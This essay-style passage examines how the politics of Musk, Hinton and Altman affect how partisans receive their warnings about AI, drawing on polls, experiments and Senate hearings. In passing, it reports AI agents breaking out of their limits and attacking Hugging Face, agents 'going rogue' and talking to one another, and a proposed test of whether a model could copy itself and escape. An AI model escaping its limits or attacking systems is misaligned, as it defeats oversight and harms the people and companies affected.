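Buying a Tesla earns Musk money, and the neighbours can see the car. Buyers can easily punish him by refusing one, since plenty of other companies make similar cars. Believing that AI is dangerous gives Musk nothing, and hardly anybody will know about it. His turn to the Republicans could therefore have a strong effect on car sales but a weak one on beliefs about AI.

Most of the Democrats who gave up on Tesla still bought cleaner cars, but from other companies. Similarly, a liberal who rejects Musk can accept much the same warning about AI from Geoffrey Hinton, who has quarrelled with Musk in public. If most liberals did this, Musk's unpopularity would hardly affect how worried they are about AI.

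The figures for California are less reassuring. The researchers counted only the electric and plug-in cars that could qualify under the state's clean-vehicle rules, and found no sign that these gained the sales Tesla lost. Many of the buyers seem to have chosen conventional hybrids, which run on petrol, so some Californians who rejected Musk apparently rejected fully electric cars too. The estimate rests on one state's data and is less certain than the national one, but it raises the possibility that some people who reject a messenger also drop the cause he is known for.

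People's feelings about Musk affected their opinion of Tesla far more than their opinion of carmakers in general. In the AP-NORC poll of June 2025, Republicans had a better opinion of Tesla than Democrats did, but the partisan gap was much smaller for Ford and General Motors, and there was none for Toyota. By analogy, a Democrat who distrusts Musk might refuse to use Grok, xAI's chatbot, without becoming any more afraid of AI as a whole.

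Disliking Musk and distrusting his cars are both reasons not to buy one. With AI, the two attitudes can support opposite views. A Democrat who wants to contradict Musk's warnings has reason to say that AI is safe, while one who distrusts him as a builder of AI has reason to say that it is dangerous. Since the summer of 2026, when Musk began telling people to enjoy the ride, a Democrat who fears AI can both contradict him and distrust what he builds.

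## Geoffrey Hinton as a scientist and as a critic of Trump

Geoffrey Hinton looks better placed than Musk to persuade both parties. He helped invent the methods behind modern AI, he does not run an AI company, and he first became famous for his research. But he has also become one of Donald Trump's harshest critics among scientists. If Republicans discount his warnings about AI because of that criticism, it would show that party loyalty can affect how people receive warnings even from a Nobel Prize winner.

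### Why he seemed to stand outside politics

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh. These are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. For most of the next forty years, few of his colleagues thought the approach would succeed. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error so that the program can adjust the connections to reduce it. Engineers still use this method to train large AI models. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their small company the following year for $44 million. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics.

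In May 2023, at 75, Hinton left Google. CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He had no obvious grievance, and said Google had behaved about as responsibly as a company could under capitalism. His warning also reflected badly on his own life's work, and he said he regretted some of it.

In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, a persuasive speaker needs both surprise and reliability, and Hinton's warning had both. Almost nobody expected one of the inventors of modern AI to call it a threat to humanity, and he plainly knew the subject. He gave up less than a younger researcher would have, since he also said that at 75 it was time to retire. The surprise has since worn off, and a listener who already knows his view learns little from hearing it again. By October 2024, Confino (2024) was calling him the "front man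 of alarm" in the headline of *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*.

At first Hinton offered no political programme. "I'm not a policy guy," he told The Guardian, as quoted in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). He wished there were a remedy as simple as no longer burning carbon, but he could not see one. He argued that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones, and asked people to imagine something that exceeds them in intelligence as much as they exceed a frog. He thought disconnecting such a system from the internet would not help, because it could still talk people into doing things.

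### What his estimate measures

Hinton usually puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he has used that range for different events. In a BBC interview in December 2024, it was the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years, and in a CBS interview the following April, it was the chance that AI would take control from people.

Hinton did not calculate this figure either. In 2024 he explained that his own reasoning put the danger above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other experts he respected were less worried. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. "All" is unfair, but Hinton has made at least one famous mistake. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists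 because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ plenty of them.

Hinton answered that he was not forecasting anything in particular. He said that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that they would not need to know exactly how anyone had reached the figure. As for his record, he pointed out that AI agents had now gone rogue and talked to one another, which people had once dismissed as science fiction.

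A week later he seemed to give a much smaller number. The headline of Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that he is not a doomer and that there is a 1% chance AI "will destroy us". The two figures can be reconciled if the larger one is for a takeover and the smaller one for destruction:

chance of destruction = (chance of a takeover) × (chance that a takeover ends in destruction)

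If the chance of a takeover is 10%, and a takeover would have a 10% chance of ending in destruction, the overall chance of destruction by takeover is 1%. This is only a guess at what Hinton meant, and it does not fit the occasions when he used the larger figure for extinction. A Republican looking for a reason to doubt him could find one here that has nothing to do with his politics.

### A socialist who dislikes Musk

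Hinton did not hide his politics. In the same Guardian interview of May 2023, days after news broke that he was leaving Google, he called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of the media and of the "means of computation", a joke on Marx's means of production. He also said he tended to disagree with the American government about national security. He remarked that the Defense Department, which would consider itself the only safe owner of AI, was the only group ever to have used nuclear weapons. Joe Biden was president at the time. Hinton, a British-Canadian who lives in Toronto, was well to the left of the Democrats and was not speaking for them.

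At the time, people across American politics wanted Hinton's advice. Royle reports that Hinton was preparing to talk to Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. His relationship with Musk later soured for reasons that had little to do with AI. Musk asked him on a call to join an advisory board on AI safety. Hinton told the Globe and Mail in 2024 that he had made up an excuse to hang up after 20 minutes because Musk "started rambling".

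Hinton and Musk quarrelled publicly in March 2025, when Musk was running DOGE. Thousands of academics had signed a letter asking the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to remove Musk as a fellow. Hogg (2025) reports in *Elon Musk labels Geoffrey Hinton ‘carelessly ignorant, cruel’* that Hinton, a fellow since 1998, wrote on X that the society should expel Musk for the "huge damage" he was doing to American scientific institutions. Hinton added that the reason was not Musk's conspiracy theories or "Nazi salutes". Musk had denied that his gesture at a rally after Trump's inauguration was a fascist salute. In reply, he called Hinton's comments ignorant, cruel and false, said that only "craven, insecure fools" care about awards and memberships, and asked which of his actions needed correcting. The society decided later that month not to discipline him.

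Three months before this exchange, Hinton had publicly supported Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Both men had long argued that AI could overpower humanity, and their dislike of each other does not seem to have changed either one's mind about that. A Republican who admired Musk in March 2025 could therefore have heard the same warning about AI from Musk and from Hinton, an opponent of DOGE. It would have been a good moment for a poll, because the quarrel made Hinton's politics visible without making AI the subject of the dispute.

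### Sharing a stage with Bernie Sanders

In November 2025 Hinton appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University in Washington. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) describes a conversation about mass unemployment, chatbots as companions, education, and war between robot armies. Hinton said that governments would have less reason to keep the peace once they could fight without losing soldiers. Sanders argued that the real struggle was over who controls AI and who benefits from it, and said that Musk and Jeff Bezos were not worried about working people.

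One student liked how the two men moved attention from AI itself to the people in power. That probably suited the audience, but it also changes what a listener has to accept. Someone can believe that a machine might escape human control without having any view about billionaires. Once a speaker presents the danger as a problem of oligarchy, a conservative who rejects the claim about oligarchy has a reason to doubt the danger. Cohen found this process in his welfare experiments, where the party label changed what students thought the policy was.

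In October 2025 Hinton also joined conservatives, including Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, in signing a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement had hundreds of signatures, so readers of either party could find a name they liked, and Bannon's followers could see Hinton's support for it without listening to his views on capitalism.

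### The Senate briefing

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reports that Sanders's letter to colleagues cited the incident, the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, and a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest.

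The speakers, who had an hour, were Hinton; Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped to investigate the attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, notes that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Their absence removed the suspicion of commercial interest that Musk attracts, but it also left no one to present the companies' side to senators.

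As he left, Hinton said that perhaps a year remained to set limits on the technology, according to the Greek edition of HuffPost (2026). An AI-generated summary attached to that article says that he also proposed a law requiring advanced models to have a way to shut them down, and that Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, objected that it could harm innovation. If the summary is right, Paul was objecting to the policy. He opposes a great deal of regulation and would probably have said the same to a speaker with no politics.

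Privacy may have helped, because a Republican senator can listen to a guest of Sanders behind closed doors without seeming to side with Sanders. The senator can also get more detail than a television viewer by asking a scientist follow-up questions, and Bullock's experiments suggest that such detail weakens the influence of party. But the meeting does not seem to have produced a quick agreement. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election. Talks in Congress stall for many reasons, especially just before an election, so this is weak evidence of how Republicans judged Hinton. His most quotable insult of the president came two weeks after that report.

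### "A corrupt, senile felon"

Hinton had been criticising Trump for some time. He told CNN that the technology lobby seemed to have "got to" the president and that trying to prevent any regulation was "crazy" (The Daily Beast, *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*). In June 2026 he told Scientific American that American science was in a dire state because Trump was doing all he could to undermine it. He told Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that revolutionary ideas usually come from graduate students at leading universities, and that the government was attacking those universities and keeping foreign students away. These opinions are blunt, but they concern subjects Hinton knows well.

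On 13 October 2026 The Guardian published Leyland Cecco's interview with Hinton in Toronto, in which Hinton called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". He also said that Trump understood almost nothing about AI, citing the president's decision to rename all of it "super intelligence". Hinton said the word already had a clear meaning, intelligence greater than that of people, and that calling a machine smarter does not make it so. *‘Godfather of AI’ Shreds Trump in New Interview as ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (Boniello, 2026) quotes his response to the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves. He said he was sure the oil and asbestos companies would have liked to do the same, and asked whether tobacco companies should have been allowed to design their own warning labels, in tiny dark grey letters on black.

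The interview therefore had at least three separate parts: a warning about AI, an argument for regulation, and an insult. Which part readers noticed depended a good deal on where they read about the interview.

Two left-leaning American sites put the insult in the headline. AlterNet's *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw* (Yemi, 2026) did not mention AI or Hinton's name in its headline or summary, so people who read only those would have learned only that a Nobel laureate despises the president. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) did mention the risk of extinction in its summary. Boniello's article for Mediaite, a site that covers the news media, had the insult in both its headline and its first sentence, but it also quoted Hinton's comparisons with the bus and the tobacco companies.

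Two outlets without a strong party identity opened their reports differently. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) led with the criticism of Trump's knowledge, which is still an attack on the president but is relevant to AI. Constantin's report for The Next Web, a technology site, put the insult near the end. It opened with Hinton's claim that people are creating "alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt. It then covered his reply to Huang and an open letter in which he and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack.

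Reports of the interview in conservative outlets are hard to find. The nearest comparison is Fox Business's coverage of the Senate briefing a month earlier, which focused on one of the other speakers. The headline and summary of *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) are about Tegmark, who wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, and neither mentions Hinton. The article presented AI risk as a cause that brings left and right together, and Tegmark was a convenient person to make that point. It came out before the insult, so it is not evidence that conservative editors avoided Hinton because of the insult.

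These few articles are not enough to measure media bias, but they suggest how a partisan remark can draw attention away from the warning that came with it. Left-leaning editors had good reason to lead with the insult, because their readers dislike Trump and were likely to click. Those readers were also more likely than Republicans to share Hinton's view already. If conservative outlets mostly ignored the interview, many Republicans missed both the insult and the warning. In Zaller's terms, they never received the message, so they could not resist it.

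The following week Hinton went further from his field. In the subheading of Alpañés's interview, he warns of a "fascist drift" in Silicon Valley and says that American democracy will end if Trump wins the midterm elections. The subheading appears directly under the headline about AI's chance of destroying humanity, so readers see Hinton the scientist and Hinton the partisan together.

### Trust in scientists and trust in Hinton

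Republicans trust scientists less than Democrats do, but most still trust them to some extent. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The Republican figure had fallen from 85% in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, to 61% by 2023. Pew asked about scientists in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of medicine or the climate.

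*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reasons were doubts about AI scientists' prudence and worry that their work had unintended consequences. The survey also asked whether each group was credible and unbiased, corrected its mistakes, and did work that benefited people.

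The public trusts AI scientists less than climate scientists, but political ideology was less closely related to people's views of AI scientists. News reports of the first finding leave out the second, which is more useful. Conservatives are much more suspicious of climate scientists than liberals are, while doubts about AI scientists are spread more evenly between the two groups. Hinton thus belongs to a profession whose reputation was fairly poor but not yet partisan.

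AI researchers' poor reputation might even help Hinton. He agrees with people who think the profession has been reckless, and he regrets some of what he did. Those people may treat him as an honest exception, as they would a former tobacco executive who testified against the industry. Or they may conclude that a man who spent fifty years building something dangerous has poor judgment. Surveys about the profession cannot distinguish between these reactions.

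Any claim about whether Hinton's criticism of Trump has cost him Republican support is a guess. No pollster appears to have published his favourability by party, or to have asked Americans whether they know what he thinks of Trump. Musk's ratings can be followed from month to month, but there are no ratings of Hinton from before and after he criticised the president. Polls about scientists in general cannot fill this gap, because a Republican may trust Hinton much more or much less than other scientists.

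### When Nature endorsed Biden

The best evidence on how a partisan act affects trust in a scientific source comes from the journal Nature, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang tested the endorsement's effects in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), an experiment with 4,260 Americans who had supported either Biden or Trump.

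Zhang randomly chose some participants to read about the endorsement, while the others read about a new visual design for the journal. Both groups then said how far they trusted Nature to give informed and unbiased advice on scientific questions. Zhang also offered them articles about Covid, including some from Nature on how well vaccines worked, and recorded whether they asked for them. This second measure is valuable because people can say they distrust a journal and still want to read it.

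Nature's endorsement of Biden barely changed anyone's opinion of either Biden or Trump. But Trump supporters who learned of it trusted Nature much less, and substantially fewer of them requested its articles. They also became less trusting of scientists in general. Biden supporters trusted Nature slightly more, but most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. Nicholson's experiments on political leaders found the same lopsided pattern.

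Afrouzi and colleagues had tested the same speech with different speakers. Zhang kept the source the same and changed what people knew about its politics, which is the comparison needed for Hinton's case.

Applying the result directly to Hinton is risky for several reasons. An endorsement is an official act by an institution, and readers may reasonably wonder whether the editors who chose a candidate also let politics affect which research they publish. Hinton spoke only for himself, but he insulted the president personally, which many Trump supporters would find more offensive than an editorial endorsing his opponent. Covid vaccines were already a bitterly partisan subject by 2021, so Trump supporters had other reasons to be wary of information from Nature. AI extinction was a less partisan subject in October 2026, although the gap between liberals and conservatives had been growing.

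The experiment also measured trust and demand for information, but not belief, so it does not show whether Trump supporters who read the vaccine articles were less convinced by them. Hinton's insult might make a Republican think less of him, or turn off an interview with him, without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

Two studies of individual scientists help narrow the gap. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed about 4,000 Americans profiles of invented academics whose social media posts expressed different political views. Respondents found the neutral academics most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts favoured one party, the less credible the academic and their research seemed, especially to respondents on the other side. So the penalty Zhang found for a journal also applies to a person, at least if the person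 is a stranger. Hinton's Nobel Prize gives people a reason to trust him that the invented academics lacked.

In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Some versions only described a recent finding, while others went further, including some that called for action. The scientist's credibility suffered noticeably only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he urged action on climate change or limits on emissions from coal power stations.

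Together, these experiments suggest that arguing for a policy does a scientist little harm, but taking a side between parties does more. By that standard, Hinton's comparison with tobacco labels was fairly safe, even though he was attacking Trump's policy. His insult was risky and added nothing to his argument for regulation.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving three groups the same warning. One group would read it without a name. The other two would read it under Hinton's name, and only one of those would learn that he had called Trump a corrupt, senile felon. The difference between the two Hinton groups would show how much the insult reduces his persuasiveness. Comparing the group that learned of the insult with the group that saw no name would show whether Hinton's name still makes the warning more persuasive to Republicans.

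### Speaking as a citizen

Hinton has a right to criticise Trump, even as a Nobel laureate, and some of his criticism is hard to separate from his warning about AI. If he believes that governments must regulate AI soon, and the American president is trying to prevent it, his account of the danger would be incomplete without the president. Nature made a similar defence after Zhang's results appeared, arguing that silence was not an option when a candidate posed a serious threat to science.

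Hiding his politics might also do Hinton more harm in the end. He called himself a socialist in 2023, and a conservative who discovered this after Hinton had spent years appearing neutral could feel deceived. In Pew's 2024 survey, about two-thirds of Democrats but only about a third of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Republicans, whom Hinton most needs to persuade, are therefore also less likely to want to hear a scientist talk about policy, whether or not he insults anyone.

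The more practical defence is that few voters are likely to know about his politics. Most headlines call him the "godfather of AI" or a Nobel laureate, and AI is not a subject that most people follow closely. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 60% of Republicans would trust Hinton on AI if they knew only that he was a leading scientist, and 30% would if they also knew what he had said about Trump. If one Republican in ten knows, then average trust is:

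(0.9 × 60%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 57%

The insult halves trust in him among the Republicans who hear it but lowers it by only 3 points overall. If half of Republicans knew about the insult, the overall drop would be 15 points. Zhang's experiment measured the larger effect, the one on people who know, because everyone in the treated group read about the endorsement.

The average can mislead, though, because the Republicans most likely to know what Hinton said are those who follow politics closely, among them senators, their staff, activists and journalists. They are a small share of the electorate, but they have far more influence than other voters over whether Congress passes a law on AI. They also tell other Republicans what to think of him. A senator who opposes regulation can now quote Hinton's remarks whenever someone cites him in a debate, which would tell more Republicans about Hinton's politics.

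## Sam Altman's Senate testimony and its aftermath

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, gave his best-known warning to senators in May 2023, when he asked Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI systems. Because he testified in person, there is a record of how named members of both parties responded. Two years later, when he was working with the Trump administration, he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be disastrous. His influence is harder to trace than Hinton's because both his advice and his political allies changed over those two years.

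### What he asked for in 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Democrats controlled the Senate, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the session. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and persistent critic of the AI industry.

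Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal read this sentence aloud and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs, but Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that he had not yet said what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

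Altman did not mention extinction at the hearing. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The senators were reacting to a milder and vaguer warning than the one he is now known for. Blumenthal had a stronger warning from Altman in front of him but still took it to be about employment.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

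Altman's plan would have spared most of the industry from licensing, with lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects. He told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, that the law could set its threshold by the computing power used to build a model. He preferred a threshold based on what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that existing models did not need licences and that he was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most fields. When Hawley asked about the six-month pause that Musk had endorsed, Altman opposed it.

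### How the two parties answered him

Nine Democratic and four Republican senators questioned the witnesses. Several spent their time on copyright, local news, elections or children. Seven dealt more directly with how the government should regulate AI.

| Senator | Party | Response to the idea of a licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham | Republican | Wanted an agency that could grant licences and revoke them |
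| Josh Hawley | Republican | Expected companies to capture any agency; preferred lawsuits |
| John Kennedy | Republican | Asked for specific rules; worried that Congress might regulate badly |
| Peter Welch | Democrat | Said an agency was absolutely necessary |
| Cory Booker | Democrat | Compared it with the agencies that regulate cars; said doing nothing was unacceptable |
| Mazie Hirono | Democrat | Could not yet picture a workable scheme, but agreed AGI would need one |
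| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Warned that companies would outwit an agency without money and scientists |

Support for an AI agency crossed party lines, as did doubts about it. The most enthusiastic senators were Graham, a Republican, and Welch, a Democrat, who both compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody may generate without a licence. Hawley, a Republican, said that for a hundred years American agencies had ended up under the control of the industries they regulated, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Blumenthal, a Democrat and former state attorney general, said he could think of five regulatory failures for every success.

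Graham asked all three witnesses about the same proposal, so his questions are the closest the hearing came to testing whether a senator was reacting to the message or the messenger. He was pleased with Altman and Marcus, who supported an agency, and repeatedly interrupted Montgomery, who did not. He seems to have cared much more about the answer than about who gave it.

Nobody raised Altman's politics, although he had given money to Democrats and had compared Trump's rise in 2016 with Germany in the 1930s. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, remarked instead that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". In Afrouzi and colleagues' terms, Altman had the advantage of surprise because of his job rather than his party.

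This evidence is limited because four Republicans are a small sample and senators tend to be polite to witnesses they have invited. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned that they had already talked to Altman privately, so he had won some goodwill before he testified. What senators told the public afterwards could also differ from what they had heard. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, put elections and company liability in its headline but left out Altman's request for licences.

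### The return visit in 2025

Altman next testified in the Senate on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Republicans now held the majority, and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the hearing, which was about beating China. The committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), begins with Cruz attacking plans for government testing of AI and complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman, who had asked for something stricter two years earlier, put aside his prepared remarks, said Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis.

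Cruz later asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, since someone could oppose a heavy-handed system and still want a simple licence, but Altman did not make that distinction. He talked about the need for data, chips and computing power, and said he was nervous about setting standards too early.

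In 2023 Altman argued that licences were needed because AGI was approaching, though he said it might take a long time to arrive. By his written testimony of 2025 he had stopped asking for licences, even though he was now confident that AGI would arrive while Trump was in office.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But he said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned how the world works. He may have been sincere, since he had told Welch in 2023 that a badly designed agency could slow American companies and let China get ahead. That fear had since grown from a caution about his proposal into a reason to drop it.

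Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a marked shift in stance among some of the industry's leaders. Lawmakers were friendly about the shift, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described them as largely deferential.

The parties differed more this time, but their disagreement was about regulation and had little to do with Altman. Cruz and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, both Republicans, invited the witnesses to criticise Europe and the American states for regulating too much. Schatz and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, both Democrats, wanted some safeguards. Yet Schatz said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval in advance, so Altman was rejecting an idea that no senator at the hearing still supported. Democrats directed their anger at Trump. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois accused him and Musk of sabotaging American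 research, then offered Altman and the other witnesses a tour of her state's national laboratories.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, refers to an "open AI standard", meaning technology that anyone can build on. The official transcript mistakenly has her hoping that "our OpenAI standard wins the day", as if she were promoting Altman's company.

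The two hearings are hard to compare directly because different senators sat on the two committees, a different party was in charge, and the second hearing was about competition from the start. The transcripts show that both parties received Altman warmly when he asked for regulation and again when he warned against it, but not whether he changed any senator's position.

### What his name now conveys

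Altman moved closer to Trump between the two hearings. He gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's second inauguration, and in January 2025, the day after the ceremony, he stood beside the president at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. He also wrote that he had changed his mind about Trump. OpenAI needed electricity, building permits and chips, and Altman would have had reason to court any president who could help it get them faster. Voters who saw the two men together may still have seen Altman as Trump's political ally.

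Both Altman's position and what people associated with his name had changed. In 2023, people who followed his lead would have become more favourable to licences, and those who reacted against him less favourable. By 2025 these effects had reversed, so a Democrat who came to dislike Altman because of Stargate now had a reason to support the licences he had once requested.

A poll showing that Democrats increasingly want AI regulated could therefore mean that Altman's 2023 warning had persuaded them, or that they were rejecting his 2025 advice. By the time Republicans might have seen him as an ally, he was no longer asking for regulation, so he had little chance to persuade them to support it. Musk briefly had such a chance when he backed California's bill after endorsing Trump.

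After withdrawing his proposal, Altman still said in his written testimony of 2025 that AGI would create new risks and that its full benefits depended on making it safe. But people often judge how worried someone is by what that person wants done, so a listener who hears that Altman now considers advance approval disastrous may reasonably infer that the danger has shrunk, even though he never said so.

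Each party would also see the proposed agency differently depending on who was president, since it would have answered to Joe Biden in 2023 and to Trump in 2025. In a 2025 Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. A Democrat could agree with everything Altman said in 2023 and still hesitate to give Trump's appointees control over which AI systems may exist.

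### OpenAI's reputation by party

The best evidence of a partisan change around Altman comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

To build the ranking, the Harris Poll first asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst, and used the answers to find the 100 most visible companies. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, it asked another 18,523 people to rate two companies each that they knew at least somewhat. They rated each company on six aspects of its reputation, and Harris combined the ratings into a score out of 100. It has traditionally called a score of 80 or more excellent and one below 50 critical. The scores are points on a scale,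 not percentages of people, although The Washington Times described the 2024 gap as one percentage point.

About 325 people rated each company, so the number from each party was fairly small. Suppose that 110 Republicans and 110 Democrats rated OpenAI, and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Both figures are guesses. The margin of error on the gap would then be:

1.96 × 20 × √(1/110 + 1/110) ≈ 5 points

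On those assumptions, the true gap in 2024, measured at 1 point, could easily have been zero, but chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. The 11-point increase has a larger margin of error, 7 or 8 points, because it combines the errors of two surveys, but it still looks real.

The gap alone does not show which party moved, because it would grow by 11 points if Democrats marked OpenAI down by 11, if Republicans marked it up by 11, or if smaller shifts by both added up to 11. A difference between two scores therefore cannot support the Washington Times's claim that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies left. OpenAI came 68th out of 100 overall, so any gain among Republicans did not make it widely admired.

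Altman's conduct is only one possible cause. Axios also found widening gaps for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and for Meta, TikTok and X. Anthropic, whose chief executive had clashed with the White House, had a gap of just 1 point. Harris says that technology companies generally had better reputations among Democrats in the last decade and that the pattern began to reverse in 2024. It attributes this partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Some of OpenAI's 12-point gap must therefore come from its industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also took a side when he and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025.

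Harris asked separate samples about AI itself in April and May 2026. It found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. It also found that 32% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their wages and career opportunities.

None of this measures whether people believe Altman's warnings. The Harris score rates a company with a popular product, and a Republican who admires OpenAI may be thinking of ChatGPT or of competition with China. Admiring the company could even make people less afraid of AI, as admiring Musk may have done for Republicans who like him. The 12-point advantage among Republicans is therefore compatible with their being more persuaded by Altman, less persuaded, or unaware of his warnings.

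Ratings of Altman himself by party would be more useful, but they are scarce. Many more people have used ChatGPT than can name the head of OpenAI, so a reputation score for the company may mostly reflect opinions of ChatGPT.

### Whether voters want to hear from him

In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath describes a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, in which voters said by 54% to 15% that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely. Harbath does not break that result down by party. In the same poll, 81% thought it important or essential for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs.

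These answers leave Altman in an awkward position, because voters want politicians to act on a subject that few people outside his industry fully understand. It is also unclear what respondents meant by politics. The term probably covers standing beside a president to announce an investment, but it may not cover answering a senator's questions about how dangerous a product is. Somebody could object to the announcement and still expect the testimony.

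The 54% of voters who want executives to keep quiet were also stating a principle, and Cohen's students showed how badly people judge what sways them. Some of these voters may be willing to listen when an executive agrees with them.

### Warnings that might pay

The most common objection to Altman's warnings is that they help OpenAI. Critics say the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. They also argue that licences would protect OpenAI from competition, because new companies often cannot afford the lawyers and safety tests that a rich company can.

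At Altman's 2023 Senate hearing, senators from both parties were suspicious that AI regulation could favor large companies. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Blumenthal said that rules can help "the big guys" grow and keep competitors out, and Booker returned several times to the power of a few large firms. Hawley had a similar fear, that the industry would capture a regulatory agency. Altman had just made the point himself, telling Welch that a small company might not survive a regulatory burden that OpenAI could carry.

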